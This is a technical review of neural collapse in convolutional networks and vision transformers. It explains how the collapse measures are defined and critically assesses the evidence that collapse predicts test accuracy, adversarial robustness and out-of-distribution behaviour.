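# Neural collapse as a predictor of generalisation and robustness in convolutional networks and vision transformers

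## What neural collapse is and how it is measured

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that forms in the last layers of an image classifier when training continues long after the network labels its training images correctly. The network comes to map all training images of a class to nearly the same point, and the points for different classes spread out symmetrically, as far apart as possible. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described and named the pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They found it in three families of convolutional network on seven standard image datasets, and reported that accuracy and robustness tended to improve while it formed. Researchers have since asked whether more collapsed networks perform better, and on which measures.

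The pattern forms in the terminal phase of training, which starts when the training error reaches about zero. The network keeps changing in this phase because training minimises a loss rather than the number of mistakes. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. A network that gives the right class a probability of 0.6 classifies that image correctly but still has a loss of about 0.51 to reduce. Papyan and colleagues set the start of the terminal phase at 99.9% training accuracy (99.6% for ImageNet), because several of the datasets contain mislabelled images that a network may never fit.

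### A classifier in two parts

Each of these networks consists of a feature extractor followed by a linear layer. The feature extractor, which is nearly the whole network, turns an image x into a vector h(x) of p numbers. The linear layer then computes a score ⟨w_c, h(x)⟩ + b_c for each class c, where w_c is a weight vector and b_c is a single number called the bias. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Papers use several names for h(x), but this report always calls it the penultimate features.

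A convolutional network (CNN) computes this vector by sliding small filters over the image in successive layers, on grids that get coarser with depth. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNets, which turn a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid, with 512 numbers at each position in the 18- and 34-layer versions and 2,048 in the deeper ones. The network averages each of these numbers over the 49 positions, and the 512 or 2,048 averages are the penultimate features.

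A vision transformer (ViT) works on a sequence of patches instead. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design. The model cuts the image into squares (a 224 × 224 image gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels), maps each square linearly to a vector, adds a learned code for its position, and puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front. The class token starts out identical for every image. The layers alternate between self-attention, which mixes information across the whole sequence, and a small network that processes each vector separately. The class token's final value, after a normalisation step, represents the image and has 768 numbers in the 12-layer ViT-Base. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a head with a hidden layer during pre-training and a single linear layer for fine-tuning, so when measuring collapse, the class token's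 final value is the penultimate feature vector only in the fine-tuned model.

### The four patterns

Take a training set with C classes and equally many images in each. Write μ_c for the average of the penultimate features over the training images of class c, and μ_G for the average over all of them. Two covariance matrices then divide up the spread of the features:

Σ_W = the average over all training images of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ, with c the image's own class

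Σ_B = the average over all classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

The within-class covariance Σ_W measures how far images lie from their own class mean, and the between-class covariance Σ_B measures how far the class means lie from the global mean μ_G. They sum to the total covariance. Subtracting μ_G matters because many CNNs set negative values to zero near the end of the network, so their penultimate features are never negative and μ_G lies well away from the origin.

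Variability collapse, or NC1, is the shrinking of Σ_W towards zero. Papyan and colleagues measured it as

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C

where Tr is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and † marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ_B along the directions in which the class means differ and equals zero along the rest. The formula divides noise by signal, so lower values mean stronger collapse. Multiplying every feature by ten changes both covariances by the same factor and leaves NC1 where it was.

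Suppose two classes have one-dimensional features with means +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 within each class. Then μ_G is 0, Σ_B is the average of 1² and (−1)², which is 1, and Σ_W is 0.2² = 0.04. With C = 2, NC1 is 0.04/2 = 0.02. Halving the spread to 0.1 reduces Σ_W to 0.01 and NC1 to 0.005. Because NC1 is proportional to the square of the spread, a tenfold drop in NC1 means the clusters are only about three times tighter.

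Under NC2, the C centred class means μ_c − μ_G approach equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, with the angles as large as possible. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. Centred class means sum to zero, so if they have equal lengths, they still sum to zero after each is scaled to length 1. If every pair has the same cosine t, the squared length of the sum is C + C(C − 1)t, and setting this to zero gives t = −1/(C − 1). No C unit vectors can have a lower average pairwise cosine, because the squared length of their sum cannot be negative.

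With three classes in the plane, the vectors (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2) point to the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin. They are 120 degrees apart, and the inner product of any two is −1/2, as the formula requires. With four classes, the vectors point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/3. The angle shrinks towards 90 degrees as the number of classes grows. It is about 96 degrees for ten classes and barely more than 90 for a thousand.

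An exact simplex ETF for C classes also needs at least C − 1 feature dimensions. A ResNet with 512 features has plenty for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and 2,048 features are enough for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ViT-Base, with 768 features, and ResNet-18, with 512, cannot form an exact simplex ETF for 1,000 classes however long they are trained, which matters when comparing architectures on ImageNet.

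Papyan and colleagues tracked NC2 with two numbers that should fall to zero. One is the standard deviation of the lengths ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ divided by their average. The other is the average gap, over pairs of classes, between the actual cosine and −1/(C − 1).

NC3, self-duality, ties the last layer to the features. Each weight vector w_c comes to point the same way as its class mean μ_c − μ_G. Stack the weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W and the centred class means as the columns of a matrix M. Then NC3 is

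Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the usual measure is the squared size of the difference.

Under NC4, the network picks the class with the nearest mean, so the class with the highest score ⟨w_c, h⟩ + b_c is also the class with the smallest distance ‖h − μ_c‖. NC4 is measured by the share of images on which these two rules disagree. Papyan and colleagues counted disagreements on test images, while Kothapalli (2022), in the review *Neural Collapse*, defines the count over training images.

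These patterns are not independent. Papyan and colleagues proved that NC1 and NC2 together bring NC3 and NC4 with them, provided the last layer is the best one for its features. The proof is simplest for squared error. With the features fixed, the weights with the smallest squared error are W = (1/C) Mᵀ Σ_T†, where Σ_T is the total covariance. If the within-class part is zero, Σ_T is just Σ_B, which equals M Mᵀ/C, and the formula reduces to W = M†. For a simplex ETF the pseudo-inverse is a multiple of the transpose, so every w_c is a multiple of μ_c − μ_G, which is NC3. To get NC4, expand the distance:

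‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2⟨μ_c − μ_G, h − μ_G⟩ + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖²

NC2 makes all the lengths ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ equal, so only the inner product differs between classes. The nearest class mean is therefore the one with the largest inner product, and once NC3 holds, the last layer predicts that class.

Real networks meet these conditions only roughly, and can meet some much more closely than others. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained more than 3,900 networks with different optimisers, the algorithms that update a network's weights. For each main optimiser, they took the run with the lowest NC3 among those above 99% training accuracy. The widely used optimiser AdamW equalled or beat the others on NC1 (0.01) and NC2 (0.14), but its NC3 was 0.49, against 0.10 to 0.17 for the rest. They also found that NC4 held whenever training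 accuracy was near 100%, regardless of the other measures, so a low NC4 is weak evidence of collapse.

### Reading the numbers

An NC value means little on its own, because in practice none of the measures reaches zero and their scales differ. In a ResNet9, a small CNN, trained on pictures of clothing by Zhao and colleagues, NC1 fell by 99.3% from its starting value to 0.05, while NC2 fell by only 63% to 0.29. Zhao and colleagues point out that the field has no rigorous criterion for when collapse has occurred, and they compare each value with its level at initialisation and with the lowest value in any of their runs. Other papers use a cut-off. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), for example, dates collapse to the first pass through the training data at which NC1 falls below a fixed small number.

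Papers also use different formulas for NC1. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* and *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) both replace the original with the trace ratio Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B). In the two-class example this gives 0.04 where the original gives 0.02, a difference of only a factor of two. But if we add a second coordinate in which both classes have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the trace ratio rises to 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. The original formula still gives 0.02, because the pseudo-inverse is zero in a direction where the class means do not differ. A ResNet with 512 features and ten classes has at least 503 such directions, so it may look fully collapsed by the original formula and hardly collapsed by the trace ratio. NC1 values from different papers are therefore comparable only when the papers use the same formula.

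The meanings of the labels also vary between papers. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) computed NC2 from the weight vectors instead of the class means, and used "NC4" for a different quantity, the extent to which the bias cancels the contribution of the global mean.

### Why collapse arises

The loss contains no term for symmetry, so the regularity needs an explanation. The usual explanation starts from the unconstrained features model, which Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) introduced in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*. The model omits everything below the last layer and treats each training image's feature vector as a variable that the optimiser can set freely. The justification is that modern networks have enough parameters to produce almost any set of feature vectors for their training images.

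Mixon and colleagues worked with squared error. Zhu and colleagues took the model closer to practice, with cross-entropy and weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights. For n images per class they minimise

(1/(Cn)) Σ CE(W h_i + b, y_i) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

where CE is the cross-entropy, the sum runs over all training images, y_i is the label of image i, H holds all the feature vectors, and the λ's set the strength of the penalties. They proved that if the classes are balanced and the features have at least as many dimensions as there are classes, every global minimum of this loss is fully collapsed. All images of a class share one feature vector, that vector is a multiple of the class's weight vector, and the weight vectors form a simplex ETF.

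Part of the reason is simple. With W and b fixed, the loss for every image in a class is the same function of h, a cross-entropy term plus a penalty on the length of h. This function is strictly convex and has a single minimum, so all images in the class end up with the same h, which is NC1. If the weight vectors share a common component, it adds the same amount to every class's score. This leaves the probabilities unchanged but increases the penalty, so the weight vectors sum to zero at the minimum. The full proof is needed to show that equal lengths and equal angles give a lower loss than any unequal arrangement.

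Zhu and colleagues also showed that, with more dimensions than classes, the loss has no other local minima where an optimiser could get stuck. They concluded that collapse should not depend on the training algorithm, and found it in a ResNet-18 trained with three quite different optimisers. Zhao and colleagues' AdamW result limits that conclusion. AdamW shrinks the weights separately from the loss gradient, so it does not minimise the penalised loss that the theorem covers.

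The model defines features only for the training set and, as Mixon and colleagues put it, "has no hope of generalizing to a test set". Zhu and colleagues found that collapse persisted when they trained networks on random labels. Such a network has learned no rule that could carry over to new images, so collapse on the training set cannot by itself guarantee good test accuracy. Any link between the two must depend on how the feature extractor handles images outside the training set.

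### What collapse is supposed to predict

Claims about the benefits of neural collapse concern four outcomes. Each has its own measure, and a network can do well on one and badly on another.

Test accuracy is the share of images that a network labels correctly in a held-out set from the same source as the training data. Mixon and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect neural collapse to improve it. Their argument assumes that the features of a test image land near the mean of the right class, in which case a symmetric arrangement of the class means makes it likely that those features fall on the right side of every boundary.

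Adversarial robustness is a network's resistance to small input changes designed to make it err. Papyan and colleagues used a search method, DeepFool, to find the smallest change r(x) that alters the predicted class of an image x, and averaged ‖r(x)‖/‖x‖ over 100 test images for each network. Higher values mean an attacker has to change the image more.

The other two outcomes involve out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which differ from the training data, whereas in-distribution (ID) data resemble them. OOD detection means flagging inputs that belong to no training class. In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) give the example of a medical model that should mark images from an unfamiliar scanner as unknown. A detector scores each input, with higher scores for inputs that look familiar, and accepts those above a threshold. Collapse might help because it packs the training classes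 into a few directions of the feature space and leaves the rest free for other inputs. For this reason, researchers have begun to study the eigenvalue spectrum, which describes how the variance is divided among directions.

Such a detector is evaluated with two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for the task, describes the AUROC as the probability that an ID example scores higher than an OOD example, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Suppose three ID images score 5, 4 and 3, and three OOD images score 4.5, 2 and 1. The ID image scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. In the example, a threshold that accepts all three ID images also accepts the OOD image that scored 4.5, which is one of the three OOD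 images. AUROC covers every possible threshold and FPR95 only one, so two detectors with the same AUROC can differ considerably in FPR95.

OOD generalisation concerns how well a network's features work on shifted data or on classes it never learned, rather than whether the network rejects such inputs. The common test is a linear probe, a new linear classifier trained on the frozen network's features for the new data. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the term for classifiers that measure how linearly separable a layer's features are without affecting the network's own training. Collapse looks harmful here, since a network that maps all dogs to one point has discarded the information that distinguishes breeds.

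Within a single network, a more collapsed layer can be better for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection but worse for transfer. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) reports both outcomes for two layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Averaged over eight OOD datasets, the detection error was 69% for the more collapsed layer (NC1 of 0.088) and 91% for the less collapsed layer (NC1 of 3.8). When the task was to classify the images in the same datasets, the average error was 84% for the more collapsed layer and 57% for the less collapsed one.

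## The original claim that collapse improves accuracy and robustness

The claim that neural collapse benefits a network comes from experiments on 21 convolutional networks. Papyan and colleagues trained one network from each of three families on each of seven datasets. They compared each network at the epoch (pass through the training data) when its training error first reached about zero with the same network at the last epoch. Between the two, the collapse measures kept falling, and test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 networks. They wrote in the abstract that the new geometry "confers important benefits", but their measurements show only that the benefits accompanied collapse, not that collapse caused them.

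### Training past zero error

The datasets, in rough order of difficulty, were MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes), STL-10 (larger photographs, but only 500 labelled training images per class) and ImageNet. Collapse theory assumes classes of equal size, so Papyan and colleagues cut MNIST to 5,000 images per class, SVHN to 4,600 and ImageNet to 600, about half of those available.

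VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutional layers, ResNets add each block's input to its output, and DenseNets feed each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Papyan and colleagues chose the depth for each dataset, from VGG11, ResNet18 and DenseNet40 for the digits to VGG19, ResNet152 and DenseNet201 for ImageNet.

Training lasted 350 epochs (300 for ImageNet) and used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, updating the weights from small random batches of images. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, dropped tenfold after one third of training and again after two thirds (after half and three quarters for ImageNet). Training did not use the usual data augmentation, which randomly crops or flips images, so the images were identical in every epoch. This makes zero training error easier to reach but usually lowers test accuracy.

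For each combination of dataset and network family, they trained 25 networks with different learning rates (10 for ImageNet), 480 in all. From each set, they kept the network with the lowest test error in the last epoch.

All four collapse measures fell during training, and NC1 kept falling well after the training error reached zero. Only NC4 involved test images. A low NC4 value means that the last layer and the nearest-class-mean rule agree, but they can both be wrong.

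### The gains in accuracy and robustness

The table gives Papyan and colleagues' test accuracy results, in per cent, at the epoch of zero training error and at the last epoch.

| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.40 → 99.56 | 99.32 → 99.71 | 99.65 → 99.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 92.92 → 93.31 | 93.29 → 93.64 | 94.18 → 94.35 |
| SVHN | 93.82 → 94.53 | 94.64 → 95.70 | 95.87 → 95.93 |
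| CIFAR-10 | 87.85 → 88.65 | 88.72 → 89.44 | 91.14 → 91.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.03 → 63.85 | 66.19 → 66.21 | 77.19 → 76.56 |
| STL-10 | 65.15 → 68.00 | 69.99 → 70.24 | 67.79 → 70.81 |
| ImageNet | 47.26 → 50.12 | 65.41 → 64.45 | 65.04 → 62.38 |

The median gain is 0.35 percentage points and the mean is 0.50. Most of the mean comes from three networks, the VGG and DenseNet on STL-10 and the VGG on ImageNet, which gained about 2.9 points each. The other 18 gained 0.10 points on average. Four of the gains are 0.06 points or less. The DenseNet's gain of 0.05 points on CIFAR-10 amounts to five of the 10,000 test images.

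The accuracy gains also differed by network family, averaging 1.23 points for VGG networks, 0.26 for ResNets and 0.01 for DenseNets. Excluding STL-10, DenseNets lost half a point on average. Accuracy fell only on the two datasets with the most classes, for the DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and for the ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet.

Papyan and colleagues probably inflated the gains a little by choosing the run with the best final test accuracy out of 25. This favours runs that happened to end on a good epoch, while no similar selection was made for accuracy at the epoch of zero error. The two accuracies in each cell also come from a single run, without repeats to show how much they vary by chance.

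They measured robustness with DeepFool, which treats the class boundaries near an image as flat, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats until the predicted class changes. The DeepFool score (the size of the change relative to the image) rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452 between the epoch of zero error and the last epoch. Most of the improvement during training came in this phase.

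The mean is ten times the median, so a few networks must have dominated it. If the middle network gained 0.0252, the ten above it gained at least 0.49 on average. A change that large is about half the length of the image vector, far from the barely visible changes that make adversarial examples worrying. DeepFool also finds a change that flips the prediction, but it may not find the smallest one. A higher score can therefore mean either that the decision boundary moved farther from the image or that DeepFool got worse at finding it.

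### From symmetry to margin

Papyan and colleagues had reasons to expect these benefits. The main one concerns the margin, the gap between the score of an image's own class and the score of a rival class. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*, worked out what collapse does to it. Suppose the features of every training image of class i coincide with the weight vector w_i, all weight vectors have length ρ, and there are no biases. The margin of class i over class j is then

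γ_ij = ⟨w_i − w_j, w_i⟩ = ρ² − ⟨w_i, w_j⟩

A smaller inner product gives a larger margin. The average cosine between pairs of C vectors of equal length is at least −1/(C − 1), so the smallest margin is at most ρ²C/(C − 1), and a simplex ETF reaches this value for every pair. If the features have too few dimensions for a simplex ETF, the arrangement that maximises the smallest margin is the one whose largest inner product is as small as possible, which Gao and colleagues call a Grassmannian frame.

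The margin advantage of a simplex ETF over perpendicular weight vectors of the same length shrinks as the number of classes grows. With ρ = 1 and three classes, every margin is 1.5 in a simplex ETF and 1 with perpendicular vectors. With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, the margins are 1.001 and 1, so even a perfect simplex ETF has almost no advantage.

Papyan and colleagues made a related argument by treating classification as communication over a noisy channel. A sender transmits one of C vectors of length at most 1, the channel adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and a linear rule is used to identify which vector was sent. For small σ, the probability of error shrinks roughly like exp(−β/σ²). They proved that the largest possible β is C/(4(C − 1)) and that only a simplex ETF attains it. Two corners of the simplex are √(2C/(C − 1)) apart, and an error requires noise that covers half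 that distance, d = √(C/(2(C − 1))). The probability of this is about exp(−d²/2σ²), and d²/2 is C/(4(C − 1)).

The noise here represents the spread of features around their class mean. The theorem therefore applies to test images only if their features scatter around the *training* means, equally in all directions and by a small amount. Collapse of the training features does not guarantee this. In AIhub's interview about a follow-up paper, *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), the researchers said that test features collapse much more slowly than training features. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports test features that do not collapse at all.

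### Does a larger margin mean fewer test errors?

Continued training widens the margins on training images. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, found that the smallest margin in the training set grew as the loss approached zero for a VGG11, a ResNet32 and a DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also proved that it grows without limit if the loss goes to zero, but this follows almost directly from the formula for the loss. The cross-entropy of one image is log(1 + Σ exp(−margin)), summed over the rival classes, which can approach zero only if every margin goes to infinity. Doubling all the weights in the last layer doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so a growing margin is not in itself a sign of better geometry.

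To get from training margins to test errors, Gao and colleagues used an upper bound on the probability of misclassifying a new image. For balanced classes, its leading term is

(ℜ/C) Σ 1/γ_ij

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different classes. ℜ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions available to the network can match random plus and minus signs. A further term also shrinks as the margins grow, and the last term counts training images inside the margin, of which there are none. The bound can therefore keep falling after the training error has reached zero, and Gao and colleagues offer this as the explanation for the accuracy gains in the table above.

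ℜ is too large for this argument to work. Zhu and colleagues found that networks collapse on random labels too. If a network can reach a margin γ for any assignment of signs, ℜ is at least γ. Every ratio ℜ/γ is then at least 1, and the leading term is at least C − 1. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so such a bound rules nothing out, and a decrease in it does not predict a lower error rate. The argument would need a smaller set of functions, limited to those that training on real labels produces.

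Another theorem by Gao and colleagues deals with test images more directly. Suppose the features change by at most L times the change in the image. A test image is then certain to get the right label if, for every rival class j, some training image of its own class i lies within a distance of

γ_ij / (L‖w_i − w_j‖)

Dividing by ‖w_i − w_j‖ removes the effect of scaling up the last layer, so the normalised margin is a better measure than the raw margin. But the guarantee requires training images close to every possible test image. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, and even a small CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers.

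The same formula shows a gap in the argument that collapse improves adversarial robustness. Collapse changes the features, but an attacker changes the pixels, so doubling the distance to a class boundary in feature space makes the boundary no harder to reach if L also doubles. Papyan and colleagues measured the geometry of the last layer but not L, and nothing in neural collapse keeps L small.

They also expected robustness because of numerical stability. The matrix of class means in a simplex ETF has equal non-zero singular values (the factors by which it stretches different directions), so it does not amplify noise in some directions more than others. They cited Cisse and colleagues, who forced a network's layers to have approximately this property and obtained better robustness and accuracy. However, as Kothapalli points out, that constraint applied to all the hidden layers. Collapse equalises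 the stretching only at the end of the network, after the earlier layers may already have amplified a small change in the image.

Gao and colleagues ran two sets of experiments that test the value of the symmetric arrangement itself. In the first, they fixed the last layer to a simplex ETF before training and trained each network ten times from the same random seed, changing only which class got which corner. In the second, they used ten random rotations of the whole figure instead. All the networks reached 100% training accuracy and almost zero loss, but their test accuracies differed considerably. The ideal geometry cannot explain these differences, because an exact simplex ETF has the same margins whichever class is at which corner. Gao and colleagues suggest that real networks collapse only approximately, with unequal margins, and that it may help to put similar classes such as cats and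 dogs closer together. Part of the spread may simply be ordinary variation between runs, since reassigning the corners while keeping the other starting weights is much like drawing new starting weights for the last layer.

The other experiments, by Pernici and colleagues, fixed the last layer to a simplex, a cube or an orthoplex (the higher-dimensional version of an octahedron). Kothapalli's review reports that these networks performed about as well as ones with a learned last layer. A cube's corners are far from maximally separated. The smallest cube with enough corners for ten classes has four dimensions, and its neighbouring corners are only 60 degrees apart, compared with 96 degrees in a simplex ETF. If maximal separation were the main source of good test accuracy, the networks with a cube should have done clearly worse.

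### Collapse and training time rise together

Papyan and colleagues' design cannot separate the effect of collapse from the effect of further training, because it compares each network only with itself at an earlier point in training. Between the two measurements, the loss also fell and weight decay kept acting on every layer. Where the learning rate dropped after the epoch of zero error, the comparison includes the effect of that drop, and such drops often raise test accuracy on their own.

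Separating the effect of collapse from that of longer training would take a network that trains just as long but whose features are prevented from collapsing. None of the 480 runs did this. The runs could still have provided weaker evidence, because 25 learning rates on the same dataset and architecture presumably gave different degrees of collapse. One could then check whether the more collapsed networks were more accurate, but Papyan and colleagues reported only the best run of each set.

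The paper's wording shifts between correlation and causation. In the introduction, convergence to the symmetric structure "tends to occur simultaneously with" better generalisation and robustness, which the data support for most of the networks. In the conclusion, it "aids in the improvement" of both, which is a causal claim. The ImageNet results fit the causal claim poorly, because the ResNet and the DenseNet kept collapsing while losing 0.96 and 2.66 points of accuracy. If collapse helped them, something else in the extra training did more harm.

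All 21 networks are also convolutional and were trained by stochastic gradient descent on unaugmented images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues published the vision transformer in the same year, too late for these experiments, so the original evidence for the benefits of collapse includes no transformers.

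## Whether vision transformers collapse as convolutional networks do

Vision transformers can collapse too, but researchers have tested them much less than convolutional networks, and the results are more mixed. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that the solutions with the lowest regularised loss are nearly collapsed in both deep ResNets and deep transformers. In experiments, a small ViT collapsed nearly as much as a ResNet on MNIST, while larger ViTs trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse.

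### The optimum in deep ResNets and transformers

Súkeník and colleagues put back the layers that the unconstrained features model leaves out and looked for the weights that minimise

loss + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

where the loss is the cross-entropy or the squared error, and the sum leaves out the biases and the layer that first embeds the input. Their ResNet is a chain of L blocks, each of which adds a correction to the feature vector x:

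x → LN(x + σ(Wx + b))

Here σ sets negative entries to zero, and LN is LayerNorm, the normalisation step that transformers use. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation, so every output vector of d numbers has length √d. The transformer adds a self-attention step to each block.

The theorem assumes that the classes are balanced, that no two training images are identical, and that λ does not change with the number of blocks, L. Under these assumptions, every global minimum (any set of weights that achieves the lowest possible penalised loss) gets closer to full collapse as L grows, with NC1, NC2 and NC3 all going to zero. The distance from collapse shrinks at least about as fast as 1/√L. Since NC1 is proportional to the square of the spread, the upper bound on NC1 is about 17 times smaller for 34 blocks than for 2.

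These networks differ somewhat from the ones people use. The ResNets have no convolutions. The vision transformer has one attention head per layer, each patch can use information only from earlier patches, and the prediction comes from the last patch instead of a class token.

### Why depth makes collapse cheap

The proof splits the penalised loss into two parts: the penalty on the earlier layers, and a part that depends only on the features and the last layer. The second part is an unconstrained features model in which every feature vector has length √d, and its minima are fully collapsed. No network's penalised loss can be lower than this minimum, because the earlier layers only add to the penalty. If deep networks can produce collapsed features with almost no penalty in the earlier layers, the deep networks with the lowest penalised loss must therefore be nearly collapsed.

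A one-dimensional example shows why the penalty vanishes. Suppose a network must turn 1 into e^a, and each of its L blocks multiplies its input by 1 + x, where x is the block's weight. Setting x = a/L gives (1 + a/L)^L, which approaches e^a, and the sum of the squared weights is L(a/L)² = a²/L. With a = 2, the sum is 0.4 for 10 blocks and 0.04 for 100. Without the residual connection, each block would multiply by x alone, so x would have to be near 1 and the sum would grow in proportion to L.

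For a whole training set, Súkeník and colleagues give each training image its own group of blocks. These blocks respond only to that image and move its vector in small steps along a curve until it is close to the point for its class. Another group for each class then draws the vectors of its images together. Doubling the number of blocks halves each step and roughly halves the total penalty. In the transformer, the first attention layer mixes the patches so that different images give different vectors. The later attention layers have zero weights, so the rest of the network is a ResNet.

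This construction sends each image to the point for its label, whether or not the label is correct, so the theorem also holds for random labels and cannot by itself imply good test accuracy. In the constructed network, a new image far from all the curves would pass through the blocks unchanged. The true optimum may handle new images better, but the proof does not show that.

### Blocks with two linear layers

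The result is weaker for blocks with two linear layers, which are closer to those in real ResNets and ViTs. In the one-dimensional example, each block now multiplies by 1 + x², so x has to be √(a/L), and the total penalty on the two weights in each block is 2a across the network at any depth. Súkeník and colleagues proved that collapse is still optimal in the limit if the weight decay on the earlier layers shrinks with depth (faster than 1/log L) while the decay on the last layer stays constant.

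If weight decay does not shrink as depth increases, the optimum generally stops short of collapse. Moving the features the last small distance ε adds a penalty proportional to ε but lowers the loss by only about ε², because the loss is flat around the collapsed solution. For small ε, the penalty outweighs the reduction in loss. Most practitioners use the same weight decay at every depth, so exact collapse is probably not optimal for the networks they train.

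Súkeník and colleagues tested these predictions with networks of 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34 blocks and 64 features, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. They trained five networks per setting for 5,000 epochs, more than ten times as long as Papyan and colleagues did. With one linear layer per block and a weight decay of 0.005, NC1, NC2 and NC3 all fell with depth in both ResNets and vision transformers. They also fell in ResNets with two layers per block on MNIST when the weight decay was 0.005/L. With a constant decay of 0.0025, the measures hardly changed with depth, as the argument above predicts. Súkeník and colleagues tracked only the geometry, so their experiments do not show whether the deeper, more collapsed networks were more accurate.

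### Whether training finds the optimum

A theorem about global minima does not establish that a given training run reaches one. Zhu and colleagues showed that the unconstrained features model has no bad local minima, but that result does not carry over to deep networks.

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies chains of weight matrices without residual connections or weight decay. It proves that with three or more matrices and at least four classes, collapse is only a local optimum. Arrangements that use fewer directions do better, because a matrix of a given size stretches each direction more when it acts on fewer of them, and this advantage multiplies along the chain.

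With ten classes and a chain of four matrices, and with the matrices and features all scaled to size 1, the formulas of Garrod and colleagues give an output of size 1/81 if the features are collapsed and 1/4 if the ten class points are evenly spaced on a circle. If the outputs were the same size, the smallest margin on the circle would be about 12 times smaller than with collapsed features. But the circle's output is 20 times larger, so its margin is about 1.6 times larger. Garrod and colleagues suspect that such solutions generalise worse, because larger outputs make a network more confident without helping it tell classes apart.

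When they trained these chains, the number of directions in use fell with depth. They also proved that in very wide networks, random starting weights push early training towards collapse, which may explain why collapse is so common even where it is not optimal. Residual connections remove this particular problem because, as Súkeník and colleagues point out, a residual chain can put the collapsed solution in one layer and set the others to zero.

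Networks with nearly the same training loss can differ in how far they collapse. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet9 once with momentum 0.7 and once with 0.9, keeping the other settings the same. Both runs ended with almost exactly the same training loss, but their collapse measures differed considerably. Weight decay also affects collapse. The same network's lowest NC1 was about 0.2 after 2,000 epochs without weight decay and about 0.02 after 200 epochs with it.

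### A small vision transformer on MNIST

For *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Anamika Paul Rupa trained a ViT with six layers and 128 features on MNIST, first with cross-entropy and then with squared error. Its test accuracy was 98.8%, and its NC1 (the trace ratio) levelled off at 0.015 to 0.021. Rupa also trained an MLP (a network of fully connected layers) and a ResNet-20 on MNIST in two phases, and counted them as collapsed when NC1 fell below 0.01, a threshold the ViT did not reach.

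| Network | Optimiser | Epoch when NC1 fell below 0.01 | Feature length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 5 hidden layers | Adam | 297 on average | 1.08 |
| ResNet-20 | SGD | 110 | 5.87 |
| ViT, 6 layers | AdamW | not within 800 epochs | 12.67 |

The ViT's NC1 of 0.015 to 0.021 means that its clusters were only about 20 to 45% wider, relative to the distances between classes, than the cut-off allows. Its NC1 first fell below 0.05 at epochs 400 to 420, later than in the other two networks.

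Attention may not be the cause. The three networks were trained with different optimisers, and the ViT used AdamW, which Zhao and colleagues found hinders full collapse. The activation function may also matter. Rupa had to use a looser cut-off of 0.05 for MLPs with GELU, the smooth activation that most ViTs use.

The squared-error phase probably helped the ViT collapse. When Rupa trained the MLP for 600 epochs with cross-entropy alone, NC1 never fell below 0.076, although training accuracy was nearly perfect from early on. Most ViTs train only with cross-entropy, so they may collapse less than this one did.

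The ViT's stable feature length is not separate evidence of collapse. The length was nearly the same in all three runs (12.67 ± 0.13), but the final LayerNorm fixes it near √128 ≈ 11.3 whether or not the features have collapsed. Before that LayerNorm, the class token's length was 907 ± 141. The MLP and ResNet-20 also reached a stable length at collapse, but in the MLP, training sets that length. When Rupa multiplied the MLP's features by 0.3 or by 3 and resumed training, the length returned to between 1.05 and 1.10.

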